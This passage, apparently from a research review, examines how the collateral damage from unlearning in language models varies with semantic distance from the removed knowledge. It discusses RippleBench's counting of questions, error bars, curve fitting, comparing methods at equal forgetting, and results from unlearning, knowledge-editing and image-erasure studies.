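With a single target, each question has one distance. RippleBench has 584 targets, and its models were meant to unlearn all of them in the same run, so a question can have several distances. The topic of herd immunity, for example, might be at rank 6 for vaccination and rank 300 for the influenza B virus. Rinberg and colleagues count each question once for every target whose list includes its topic, at the topic's rank in that list. This turns 352,961 different questions into 2,727,494 entries, about 7.7 per question.

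The entry at rank 300 is misleading. If the model got worse at herd immunity because it lost vaccination, the curve also counts that loss as damage 300 ranks from a target. Suppose unlearning lowers scores by 20 points on topics close to any target and by 2 points on topics far from all of them. If 15% of the questions in a far bin are close to some other target, the bin's average drop is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7 points. Damage far from all targets then looks more than twice as large as it is. The near bins don't have this error, because a topic close to one target is close to something the model lost.

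Anyone with the dataset can count the share. It could be substantial, since the first 50 ranks of the 584 lists contain 29,200 places and the dataset has only about 70,600 topics. Because the lists overlap, fewer than 29,200 different topics fill those places, but these topics are also likely to appear far down many other lists.

Rinberg and colleagues chose to count every distance for simplicity and comparability between methods, and they mention the alternative of keeping only the smallest. Under that rule, herd immunity would appear once, at rank 6, and the far bin in the example would correctly show 2 points. I​t has drawbacks of its own:

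- Far bins lose many of their questions, so their error bars widen.
- One bad match is enough to misplace a topic. The album *Agent Orange*, at rank 1 for the herbicide, would count as adjacent to the removed knowledge even if it were far from every other target.
- The smallest distance tends to shrink as the number of targets grows, so a curve for 584 targets isn't directly comparable with a curve for ten.

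The smallest distance still seems the better default when one unlearning run removes many targets. Plotting the curve both ways takes little work, and the size of the gap between the two curves' floors at large distances would show how much the repeated questions matter.

### Error bars

Suppose a bin has 2,600 questions, about as many as RippleBench has at each rank, and the original model answers 70% of them correctly. After unlearning, 6% of the questions turn from right to wrong and 4% turn from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 2 points. Scoring each question's change as 1, −1 or 0, the standard error of the loss is

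√((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) / 2,600) = 0.0062,

or 0.62 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 points, so the loss is probably between 0.8 and 3.2.

This calculation pairs the two models' results on each question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Treating 70% and 68% as scores from separate exams would give a margin of 2.5 points, too wide to distinguish the loss from zero. Pairing narrows the margin because most questions are easy for both models or hard for both. It helps less if unlearning changes many answers in both directions. If 20% of answers go from right to wrong and 18% from wrong to right, the loss is still 2 points but the paired margin is 2.4, so both percentages are worth reporting.

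The margin of 1.2 points applies if the questions are independent. But RippleBench has five questions from each article, and a model that loses one fact about rhinovirus is more likely to lose another. If the changes for two questions on the same topic have a correlation of r, and each topic has m questions, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With m = 5 and r = 0.2, the factor is √1.8 = 1.34, and the margin becomes 1.6 points.

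The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but factors of this size are common. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard errors for single models 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large on three benchmarks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

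Resampling by topic, a form of the bootstrap, avoids the need to estimate the correlation. The 2,600 questions in the example cover 520 topics. The researcher draws 520 topics at random, allowing repeats, and includes all five of a topic's questions each time it is drawn. The researcher then computes the loss on this sample and repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The error bar is the range covering the middle 95% of the computed losses.

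Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where a formula gives the same answer. It is much more useful for a whole curve, because resampling topics from the entire pool and recomputing every bin each time also gives error bars for the difference between two bins and for any line fitted through them. When a topic appears at several distances, each resample must draw it or leave it out at all of them together. Treating all 2.7 million entries as independent could make standard errors too small by a factor of √7.7, or about 2.8, even before accounting for the five questions per topic.

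Noise comes from both the choice of questions and randomness in the models' answers, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the randomness in the answers is typically the larger source. For multiple-choice questions, scoring by the probability of the correct answer removes this randomness. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this cuts the variance to a third of what a single sampled answer gives. Always taking the model's most probable answer also removes the randomness, but in the same example the variance is as high as with a single sampled answer.

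Error bars computed across test questions don't measure how much the curve would change if unlearning were run again. Ko and colleagues' repeated runs showed how much a method's results can vary with the random seed, so attributing a curve to a method, rather than to one model it produced, requires several runs.

Comparing many methods also produces false differences by chance. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so testing every pair in ten bins takes 280 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 14 would look significant even if the methods were identical. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference 19% of the time. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, reduced this to 4%. On real answers from six models, three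 of five apparent differences remained significant after the correction. For damage curves, choosing one or two comparisons in advance, such as the loss in the farthest bin, keeps the correction small.

Mandujano Reyes also recommends a statistical model in which each question, and each group of questions, has its own difficulty. That difficulty is the same for every language model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. Damage that varies by topic remains after the subtraction, so a damage curve analysed this way needs an extra term for how strongly each method affects each topic. Resampling by topic accounts for this variation automatically.

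### Fitting a line through the bins

Binned averages with error bars represent the data most faithfully and are often enough. If noise makes the averages jump up and down, monotone regression gives the closest curve that never rises with distance. It averages neighbouring bins wherever the loss goes up. For six equally large bins with losses of 12, 7, 8, 3, 2 and 3 points, it returns 12, 7.5, 7.5, 3, 2.5 and 2.5.

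Monotone regression assumes that damage declines with distance, which may be what the researcher wants to prove. Losses of 3, 4, 2, 4 and 3 have no clear trend, but the method fits them as 3.5, 3.5, 3, 3 and 3. It would also hide a real peak in the middle of the curve. To test for a decline, the researcher can shuffle the distances among the topics many times, refit the curve each time, and count how often the fitted drop is at least as large as the observed one.

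A formula can summarize the curve in a few numbers. A natural choice is

damage at distance x = b + a · exp(−x/λ),

where b is the estimated far floor, a is the extra damage next to the target and λ sets how quickly that extra damage fades. It halves every λ · ln 2, which we can call the half-distance. With b = 2, a = 10 and λ = 100 ranks, the loss is 12 points at the target and the half-distance is 69 ranks. The loss falls to 7 points at rank 69 and 4.5 at rank 139, then levels off near 2. The fit should leave out questions about the target itself.

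Estimating b accurately requires data far from the target. A curve with b = 0, a = 12 and λ = 130 stays within about 0.12 points of the first curve up to rank 100, too close for any realistic test to tell them apart over that range. At rank 500, however, the predicted loss is 2.1 points on the first curve and 0.3 on the second. Their half-distances also differ, at 69 and 90 ranks.

Researchers should compare even a good exponential fit with simpler shapes. A flat line would mean that distance made no difference. A step, with one level of damage up to some distance and a lower level beyond it, would mean that damage drops at a boundary, such as the edge of biology. The researcher can fit all three shapes to four fifths of the topics, check how well each predicts the losses on the rest, and repeat until every topic has been in the test group. If the step predicts as well as the exponential,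 one near score and one far score would describe the damage almost as well as the full curve, provided the boundary between near and far was in the right place.

### How the axis changes the shape

The fitted shape depends on the distance measure. The invented losses below are for a single target, with each topic's distance given both ways.

| Retrieval rank | Cosine distance | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|
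| 1 | 0.10 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 3 |

The losses form a straight line when plotted against cosine distance. The line would reach zero at 0.30, so this plot suggests no floor. When the same four losses are plotted against rank, two thirds of the decline happens in the first tenth of the axis and the rest is gradual, which suggests rapid decay towards a floor near 3 points. The fitted floor, b, therefore depends partly on the choice of axis, and it shouldn't replace the loss measured at the largest distances.

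For a single target, changing from rank to cosine distance stretches parts of the axis and compresses others but keeps the topics in the same order. The direction of the trend and the losses at the two ends therefore stay the same. Monotone regression applied topic by topic also gives the same values, because it uses only the order. With several targets, the conversion between rank and cosine distance differs from target to target, so switching axes moves topics between bins and can change even the end values.

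We could make almost any steadily falling curve exponential by stretching its distance axis in the right places. Whether a curve looks smooth also depends on the axis. If no article has a similarity to the target between 0.90 and 0.70, a gradual decline over that gap would appear on the rank axis as a sudden drop between two adjacent articles. So when Rinberg and colleagues describe the recovery under ELM as smooth, they mean smooth as a function of cosine similarity in the embedding model they chose. A half-distance likewise means little without the name of the distance measure and, for cosine, the embedding model.

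### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

A method can have a low damage curve because it removed little. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, trained the unlearned Llama models that RippleBench tests, saving eight evenly spaced checkpoints for each of eight methods. They rated each checkpoint by its drop in score on WMDP biology questions minus its drop on general tests, and picked the highest-rated one for each method. Accuracy on the biology questions was 70% before unlearning and 24–32% at the chosen checkpoints. ELM was at the level of guessing, while a version of RMU with added adversarial training was still 7 points above it.

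Selecting checkpoints this way also favours those with little damage far from the target, because general tests such as MMLU mostly cover distant subjects. This is sensible for choosing a model to release, but it makes the checkpoints a poor basis for comparing far floors.

To compare methods fairly, the researcher chooses a level of forgetting that every method reaches, then finds each method's checkpoints just above and just below that level. Interpolating between the two checkpoints gives the damage in each bin at the chosen level. In this invented example, forgetting is the drop in accuracy on target questions, and damage is the drop in accuracy in a middle bin.

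| Method and checkpoint | Forgetting, points | Damage, points |
|---|---|---|
| A, sixth | 32 | 4 |
| A, seventh | 40 | 6 |
| A, final | 44 | 9 |
| B, final | 36 | 7 |

A is the gentler method when the two are compared at the same amount of forgetting. At 36 points of forgetting, A is halfway between its sixth and seventh checkpoints, with about 5 points of damage. Comparing only the final checkpoints would wrongly favor B, which has 7 points of damage there to A's 9.

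The chosen accuracy level has to be above guessing, which is 25% on four-choice questions. Once accuracy falls that far, measured forgetting stops but further training may continue to do damage, so two checkpoints with the same score can have very different damage curves. A method may also pass the chosen level more than once. Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy under ELM drops sharply early in training and then partly recovers. Using the first checkpoint that reaches the level is reasonable, as long as the same rule applies to every method.

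Loss on the forget texts can keep rising past the level that random guessing would give, and Wybitul and colleagues used it for their comparisons. But a model can have a very high loss just because it gives a few relevant words almost no probability. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their experiments on removing Spanish from a bilingual model by training a small adjustment to the model's output scores before measuring the loss.

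For their Wikipedia models, they also plotted forget loss against retained loss throughout training, once for general subjects and once for subjects close to biology. These plots let a reader compare the methods at any level of forgetting. Making one for each distance bin would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the level of forgetting.

Some studies hold retention equal instead. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) mixes the weights from before and after unlearning:

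mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights.

It uses the largest α that keeps performance on other data close to its original level, then compares how much each mixed model has forgotten. *GRU* (2025) does the same with retention fixed at 85%, 90% or 95%. This suits a developer who can tolerate only a certain loss, but it forces the models to have similar overall damage, which a damage curve is meant to compare. Adjusting α until each model reaches a chosen score on the target questions could hold forgetting equal instead. That would be useful for methods with only one published checkpoint.

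The normalized ratio cannot replace matching, because dividing damage by the amount of forgetting assumes that the two grow in proportion. For example, a method might raise the log perplexity of distant text by 0.02 when it has raised that of the forget set by 0.5, and by 0.15 when it has raised that of the forget set by 1.0. Its normalized ratio would go from 0.04 to 0.15 even though the method had not changed.

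Matching also has a margin of error. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so an accuracy of 30% is uncertain by about plus or minus 2.5 points. Resampling both the target questions and the test topics, and repeating the match each time, includes this uncertainty in the error bars of the final comparison.

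## What the measured curves show

Published measurements usually show the most collateral damage close to the target. Results vary much more for how much damage remains far away, and most measurements cover too few distances to show whether the decline is gradual or sudden.

### Eight methods on one model

The most detailed curves so far come from Rinberg and colleagues, who used eight unlearning methods to try to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP covers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested gradient difference, RMU, RMU with added adversarial training, ELM, representation rerouting and TAR. They also tested RepNoise, which trains the model to turn harmful inputs into random noise internally, and PB&J, which removes knowledge through projections of the model's activations.

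The original model scored well at every distance, so the curves don't simply follow the difficulty of the questions. After unlearning, accuracy was lowest near the target and mostly recovered farther away. It recovered smoothly under ELM, but stayed well below the original at every distance under gradient difference and TAR. The first version of the paper reports losses of more than 25% at rank 1 for those two methods, and more moderate losses for representation rerouting, PB&J and adversarial RMU.

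The 25% figure is "relative to baseline", which could mean two things. For a model that started at 70%, a relative loss of 25% would leave 52.5%, and a loss of 25 percentage points would leave 45%.

The first version also reports some remaining loss past rank 50. This is weak evidence of damage to distant knowledge, because topics at rank 50 are still close to the target when a field has many related topics. On the influenza list, ranks 50–100 contain other respiratory viruses, such as rhinovirus. The losses under gradient difference and TAR at ranks 500 and above are better evidence, although topics that appear at several ranks may inflate these losses.

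ELM's smooth recovery is an average over 584 targets, and averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose unlearning lowers scores by 20 points on every topic within some boundary around each target and has no effect beyond it. If the boundaries are spread evenly between rank 0 and rank 400, the average loss is 20 points next to the target, 10 points at rank 200 and zero at rank 400. The average curve is a straight line, even though the damage around each target ends abruptly. Separate curves for a few dozen targets would show whether recovery is gradual or abrupt, provided each bin was wide enough to hold a few hundred questions.

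### Do all eight methods damage distant knowledge?

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight methods lose accuracy on distant topics. Their plots of the training checkpoints don't support this for representation rerouting and PB&J, which stay near the original accuracy far from the target even late in training. Both methods could still lose a point or so there. With thousands of questions in the far bins, such a loss might be statistically significant, but it would matter far less to a user than the persistent losses under TAR.

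Representation rerouting and PB&J also did less damage at rank 1, so they may simply have removed less. The checkpoints that Che and colleagues selected all scored between 24% and 32% on WMDP's biology questions, so a very large difference in forgetting is unlikely. A moderate difference is still possible because these scores are so close to guessing. Comparing the methods at equal forgetting, as described above, would show whether these two do less collateral damage.

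The checkpoints also show how the curves develop during training. RMU keeps lowering accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. Under ELM, accuracy near the target drops sharply at first and then partly recovers, so stopping early could give a worse model than training to the end. For gradient difference, the first version of the paper describes a steep early decline followed by a recovery, while the revised version says that intermediate checkpoints sometimes do better than later ones. Both descriptions can be true if accuracy rises and falls more than once, but they suggest opposite answers about when to stop.

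Methods that lost more accuracy at rank 1 also tended to lose more at ranks 50 and 500. Rinberg and colleagues infer that the trade-off between forgetting and collateral damage is much the same at every distance. The pattern could arise because stronger unlearning scales up the whole curve, or because it makes the model worse at multiple-choice questions in general.

Suppose the loss at rank 1 grows from 10 to 20 points during training. If the whole curve scales up, a loss of 1 point at rank 500 would double to 2. If the model is instead getting worse at everything, that loss would grow to about 11. A developer could reduce the general decline by training on varied retained text, but would need retained text close to the target to reduce the scaling.

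The revised version reports that the curves keep a similar shape on other base models. This was tested on four model families for ELM but only two for RMU, although a figure caption says four, so the evidence for RMU is thin. Results for these two methods also tell us little about the other six methods. Wybitul and colleagues found fourfold differences in damage between models trained on the same articles, which is a good reason to expect exceptions.

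### Exact benchmark questions and their neighbours

Damage falls most between WMDP's own biology questions and generated questions about topics one step away (rank 1), which suffer far less from unlearning. The checkpoints Che and colleagues chose lost 38 to 46 points on the WMDP questions. At rank 1, according to the first version, the two most destructive methods lost only a little over 25%, and the rest lost less.

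Rinberg and colleagues call this gap "The Bomb-Next-Door" and give two likely causes. One is that current methods suppress the surface form of the unwanted material but leave the underlying concepts in place. The other is that words with several meanings, such as "mole" (a unit in chemistry and an animal in zoology), create misleading neighbours.

Words with several meanings can't explain much of the gap. Rinberg and colleagues judged fewer than 1% of their topic matches surprising. If 1% of the nearest topics were unrelated to the target and lost nothing, an average loss of 20 points would shrink to 19.8.

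The explanation based on surface form is more plausible. Most unlearning methods train models on biology papers and never use the WMDP questions, so these models can't have learned to fail on the questions' exact wording, but they could have learned to fail on technical vocabulary that the papers and questions share. The word search in *SHRED* fits this, since most of the biology questions have a long answer word that also appears in the forget texts. Questions based on Wikipedia articles may use less of this vocabulary.

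Rewording a question can also recover facts that were supposedly removed. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this by calling a person or thing by another name, or by asking a question that takes several steps of reasoning. But they didn't measure how much of the gap in RippleBench comes from surviving knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that the two sets of questions are different tests. People wrote the WMDP questions to stand in for hazardous specialist knowledge, and a language model wrote the others from encyclopedia articles. Suppose a model scores 75% on both sets and then loses all its specialist knowledge of the target. It might fall 50 points on the WMDP questions, to 25%, but only 30 points on the generated ones, to 45%, because there it can still use general knowledge and rule out badly chosen wrong answers. The 45% is invented but reasonable, since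 Mechanical Turk workers who couldn't see the source facts scored 47.6% on the easier biology questions.

The human checks in RippleBench can't rule out a difference between the generated questions and WMDP's, because workers saw only the generated ones. "Distance 0" also means the WMDP questions in one appendix and generated questions about the target topics in another, so a reader could easily mistake a change of question source for a change in distance.

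Checkpoint selection probably also widens the gap. Che and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint partly by WMDP score, which favours checkpoints that happened to score low on those particular questions. The effect should be small because there were only eight checkpoints to choose from.

The question test by Su and colleagues used the same source and format for all questions, and accuracy still fell 9.3 points on the forget set, compared with 3.6 points on other passages from the same subject. But they had used gradient ascent directly on the forget passages, whereas most of the methods in RippleBench trained on papers rather than the text behind the questions. We should therefore expect a smaller gap in RippleBench once the formats match.

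The dataset has the questions needed for a direct test. If the unlearned models do as badly on the generated questions about the target topics as on WMDP's questions, the jump in accuracy between the target and its nearest neighbour is real. If they do about as well as they do at rank 1, most of the gap comes from the difference in questions.

### Text derived from the removed material

When knowledge close to the target survives, that may be a success or a failure, depending on what the developer wanted to remove. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a case where it counts as a failure. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make it forget one of the novels. That novel came out after the model's original training data ended, so the model could have learned it only from the fine-tuning. The other novels served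 as the retain set in training.

They then scored each sentence of the fan fiction with Min-K% Prob, which uses the probabilities of the least likely tokens in a sentence. If even those tokens get a fairly high probability, the model has probably seen the sentence before. They measured each sentence's distance from the removed novel as its average distance, in the model's last layer, to the 100 nearest sentences in the novel. Sentences farther from the novel looked less forgotten.

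A good damage curve should have this same slope, but Jia and colleagues see it as a problem. Fan fiction borrows characters and settings from its source, so a publisher who wants a novel removed would probably want the model to do worse on the fan fiction too. Someone who asks about allergies after virology has been removed wants the model to answer as well as it did before. A steep curve near the target is therefore good only if the questions there test knowledge that should stay.

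The model had also trained on the fan fiction, which weakens the experiment. The model could have learned those sentences from the fan fiction alone, so retaining them doesn't prove that it retained anything from the novel.

Jia and colleagues' larger test replaces fan fiction with new sentences. They first train a copy of the original model on the forget set. The model then continues sentences from the forget set, and a program repeatedly rephrases the results in words that the trained copy favours while pushing them away from the forget set in the model's embedding space. A new sentence has to pass three checks:

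- Training on the forget set makes the sentence clearly more likely, which suggests that it draws on that material.
- The original model finds the sentence reasonably fluent.
- The sentence lies at least 1.5 times as far from its nearest neighbours in the forget set as the forget sentences typically lie from theirs.

Jia and colleagues built sets of 100 such sentences for three language models and three forget sets (the novel, toxic online comments and WMDP's biology material). They removed each forget set with NPO and with RMU, then compared the new sentences with the removed ones on seven measures of forgetting, making 126 comparisons in total. In 61.1% of these, the averages for the new and removed sentences differed by more than half a standard deviation. These differences were uneven across forget sets and in direction.

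| Forget set | New sentences look less forgotten | New sentences look more forgotten | Difference under half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| WMDP biology | 15 | 7 | 20 |

The evidence is strong for the novel and mixed for the other two. Six of the seven reversed results for biology come from one measure, the zlib ratio, which divides a sentence's likelihood by a figure based on how much a compression program shrinks it. The ratio therefore depends on the sentence's wording as well as the model's knowledge.

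The comparison also uses only scores from after unlearning. Models tend to assign high probability to sentences they have written, so part of the gap may have existed beforehand. On Llama-3, the gap grew for most measures when Jia and colleagues required the new sentences to be farther from the forget set, and for the novel it appeared in all four repeated runs. Neither finding makes up for the lack of scores from before unlearning. Subtracting those scores, as the knowledge-delta does, would be an easy improvement.

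The new sentences also show how much two measures of distance can differ. When Jia and colleagues grouped the novel's sentences into topics by the words they use, 87% of the new sentences fell into the novel's five largest topics. With a method based on embeddings, 63% didn't fit any topic. An embedding axis would therefore place many of them well away from the target, where their survival would look like preserved general knowledge. These sentences were built to have this property, and it's unclear how common it is in ordinary text. If it is common, part of the recovery at the far end of a damage curve could be knowledge the developer meant to remove.

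### Ten subjects from Wikipedia

Su and colleagues measured damage at fewer distances but ran many more removals. They used 100 forget sets, ten from each of ten Wikipedia subjects. They removed each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once each with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which produced 600 unlearned models. Each model has a single target, so no passage can be close to one removed subject and far from another.

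Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity on average to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages from the same subject and 2.42 times on the nine other subjects. The averages came in the same order for all six combinations of model and method, but their size varied widely. On the forget set, gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity by at most 1.65 on either model.

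Gradient ascent has no term that protects other text, so the damage to distant passages is unsurprising. The ratio of 2.42 is best read as the damage from an unrestrained method, not as a typical floor for distant text. Individual passages also varied widely around the averages. Some distant passages barely changed or became slightly easier to predict, while many others became several times harder to predict under gradient ascent.

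In the question test, the last two groups were much closer, with losses of 3.6 points on the same subject and 2.9 points on other subjects. Su and colleagues report no error bars for these losses. If unlearning changed a tenth of all answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, establishing a difference of 0.7 points would take about 15,500 independent questions in each group.

The original model scored 57.9% on questions about the same subject and 59.0% on the others, so differences in starting accuracy have little effect on the comparison. If the questions had four choices, the losses were 11% and 9% of the margin over guessing, respectively. By this measure, distance hardly matters outside the removed passages. The perplexity results, however, show a clear step between the same subject and the others. Unlearning may make nearby text less predictable without destroying many more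 of the facts in it, or the test may have been too small or too easy to show the difference.

Damage also varies a lot between subjects in ways that distance doesn't capture. For NPO and UNDIAL on Llama, Su and colleagues averaged the damage for every combination of removed subject and tested subject. Damage was consistently higher when the two were the same, but removing some subjects did broader damage than removing others, and some subjects were more vulnerable than the rest. The single value for "other subjects" averages over 90 pairs of different subjects, some closer together than others. Plotting those 90 values against distance would give something much closer to a curve than the current three points.

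The size of the variation between forget sets is uncertain. Su and colleagues report that, for gradient ascent on Llama, the highest value across the 100 forget sets is 2.15 times the lowest. They also give 2.15 as the ratio of the forget-set average to the average for other subjects. Those averages are 5.20 and 2.42, so the second ratio is correct and the first may be a copying error.

The 100 forget sets are also not fully independent. The smallest subject has only 202 passages, so two random sets of 50 from it share about 12 on average. Error bars for these results should come from resampling whole subjects, of which there are only ten.

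The ten subjects can't show whether damage falls smoothly with distance, because Su and colleagues left out the passages that fitted none of them. A passage on the history of medicine might lie between a group about diseases and a group about wars, and would be left out for that reason. Without these intermediate passages, a smooth decline and a sharp drop at the edge of a subject would produce the same three averages. Testing the saved models on the discarded passages would supply much of the missing data without any new unlearning runs.

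### Curves based on the model's representations

Xu et al. and Dahal et al. both found that damage is again greater close to the target when distance is computed from the language model's own representations.

Dahal and colleagues' results also allow a rough estimate of the loss for near and distant facts. Before unlearning, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.92 across all retained facts. After unlearning, it was 0.75 in the most similar quarter and 0.85 in the least similar. If both quarters started at that average, the nearby facts lost about 0.17 and the distant ones about 0.07, or roughly 40% as much. This is another sign that the damage has a floor, although every fact in this test shares a subject with a removed fact, so none is truly far away.

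### Knowledge editing

Studies of knowledge editing examine both wanted and unwanted changes, while unlearning curves usually don't show both. According to *ChainEdit*, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that facts with similar embeddings are more exposed to an edit's harmful ripple effects, while Qin and colleagues linked the helpful effects to similar gradients.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares five editing methods and measures closeness in the layer that each method edits. Unwanted changes became more frequent as the facts to be preserved got closer to the edited one, as in the unlearning studies. Wanted changes instead spread best to facts at a moderate distance, and could become less frequent for very close facts when those needed a different new answer.

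Suppose an edit changes which club a model says a footballer plays for. The league it gives for him should also change, to the one his new club plays in. If the model stores "club" and "league" in nearly the same place, the edit may cause it to name the new club when asked for either one. Unlearning may have a similar problem when a developer wants the model to refuse one question and answer a closely related one correctly.

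The study also found more unwanted changes where the facts to be preserved were densely packed. This may matter for damage curves, because two targets can have neighbours at the same distances but in very different numbers. A well-covered field such as virology might then show more damage than a sparsely covered one. The study compared naturally occurring groups of facts and did not vary their density experimentally, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

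### Image generators

Developers can also erase concepts from image generators, for example to stop them from drawing a particular object. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a design that would also suit language models. It measures the similarity between two concepts by the cosine of their text embeddings in CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. After "car" is erased, the generator should still be able to draw similar objects, such as a bus or a truck, and dissimilar ones, such as a fork or a handbag.

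The design also includes a distance that counts changes in attributes. A prompt for a "large red car" differs from one for a "red car" in one attribute, regardless of how close the two phrases are in an embedding model. When "car" is the removed concept, the design specifies that "red car" should disappear too but "truck" should stay, even though both may be very close to "car". This separates intended from collateral damage before measurement. A comparable test for virology could list the subtopics that belong to the target and measure distance only for the rest.

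*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) erases concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion and checks how well it can still draw other concepts. Erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts and left the rest almost unchanged. The two exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells), which the model drew worse whichever concept was erased. Before any erasure, it drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the two exceptions were the bell cote and the projector.

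A few fragile items like these could produce a far floor by themselves. Suppose a test includes ten distant concepts, of which two lose 30 points and eight lose nothing. The average loss is 6 points, so the model would appear to have become slightly worse at everything. Reporting the median as well, which is zero here, would show that most of the concepts were unaffected. The same check would be useful for language models, where a distant bin may contain many facts that the model barely knew before unlearning.

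### Near and far values compared

The table lists the main results. Near values exclude the removed material itself, except in the image-classifier row for Dolgova and Stich, which uses new test images of the partly removed class. The measures differ too much to compare rows, and several studies report the direction of the trend without giving numbers for both the near and far ends.

| Study and method | Distance | Damage measure | Near value | Far value |
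|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinberg and colleagues, gradient difference and TAR | Retrieval rank | Accuracy loss | Over 25% | Still clearly above zero |
| Rinberg and colleagues, representation rerouting and PB&J | Retrieval rank | Accuracy loss | Moderate | Near zero |
| Su and colleagues, gradient ascent on Llama | Same or other subject | Perplexity ratio | 3.80 | 2.42 |
| Su and colleagues, gradient ascent on Llama | Same or other subject | Accuracy loss, points | 3.6 | 2.9 |
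| Dahal and colleagues, NEDS | Similarity of internal representations | Probability of the correct answer after unlearning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Xu and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Mahalanobis distance between internal representations | Drop in word overlap | Larger | Smaller |
| Dolgova and Stich, gradient ascent on images | Affected class or all classes | Accuracy below retraining, points | 18.6 | 2.5 |
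| *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, five editing methods | Closeness in the edited layer | Frequency of unwanted changes | Higher | Lower |
| *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, concept erasure | Related or unrelated concept | Loss of ability to draw the concept | Clear | Small, except for two fragile concepts |

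## How much of the damage distance in meaning explains

Wording and popularity can change along with distance in meaning, so even if damage falls as distance grows, that doesn't show how much distance itself contributes. A researcher can test this by predicting damage from distance alone, then checking whether adding other information improves the prediction.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

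Su and colleagues used their removals of Wikipedia passages to build a predictor of the normalized ratio, which compares the damage to a test set with the damage to the forget set. Its inputs are 80 numbers for each pair of forget set and test set, all computed before unlearning and without the language model's gradients. Some describe a single set, for example the length of its passages or how similar they are to one another. Others compare the two sets, for example the distance between their centroids or the ratio of their average lengths.

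Su and colleagues fitted the predictor with three standard regression methods. For the leave-one-domain-out test, they trained it on eight subjects and predicted the damage from removing passages on a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been left out once. They reserved a tenth subject for a final test. The best regression method explained 53–87% of the variance in damage in the leave-one-domain-out test and 58–89% in the final test, depending on the language model and the unlearning method.

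The strongest single input was the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two centroids, with a coefficient of −0.077, so a larger distance meant less damage. The next largest coefficient, 0.061, was for similarity among the forget set's own passages, so forget sets with more similar passages did more damage.

Euclidean distance between centroids also depends on how varied each set is, not only on its topic. Averaging vectors that point in many directions gives a short vector, so a varied set has a shorter centroid than a uniform one. If two centroids point the same way but have lengths of 0.8 and 0.4, their cosine distance is 0 and their Euclidean distance is 0.4.

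As a control, Su and colleagues repeated the leave-one-domain-out test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only the centroid features. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual damage, where 1 means the predictor put every pair in the right order.

| Unlearning method | Centroid features only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

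Centroid features did as well as the full set for UNDIAL, but clearly worse for gradient ascent and NPO. Based on the squared correlations, the centroids explain roughly 18% of the variation in ranking for gradient ascent, 12% for NPO and 36% for UNDIAL.

These shares may be far too low, because the same paper also reports much higher correlations for the full predictor in what it describes as the same test: 0.93 for gradient ascent, and 0.86–0.90 for UNDIAL on both language models. The choice of language model can't explain the difference, since the UNDIAL range includes Llama.

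The variance figures fit the higher correlations better. For UNDIAL on Llama, the best predictor explained 85% of the variance, which requires an ordinary correlation of at least √0.85 ≈ 0.92. A rank correlation of only 0.59 would be surprising unless a few extreme values produced most of the fit. Perhaps the lower figures compare pairs within narrower groups, but the paper doesn't report this or give enough detail to reconcile the two sets of correlations. The control is still useful for comparing centroid features with all features, but it doesn't show how much of the damage is explained by distance in absolute terms.

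### Sentence form

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, argue that similar sentence form predicts damage better than related meaning. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget facts about ten famous people, using 150 questions, and tested it on three other sets:

- Related people: 182 questions about people connected to a target by mutual Wikipedia links.
- Same profession: 150 questions about people who do the same kind of work as a target.
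- Same form: 212 questions worded like the removed ones. If the forget set asks when J. K. Rowling was born, this set might ask when Nelson Mandela was born.

To compare the form of two questions, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the fewest edits that turn one question into the other. The similarity is 1 minus this count divided by the length of the longer question. Questions with a similarity of at least 0.75 counted as having the same form. The first two sets contained only questions with a similarity of 0.4 or less to the removed ones.

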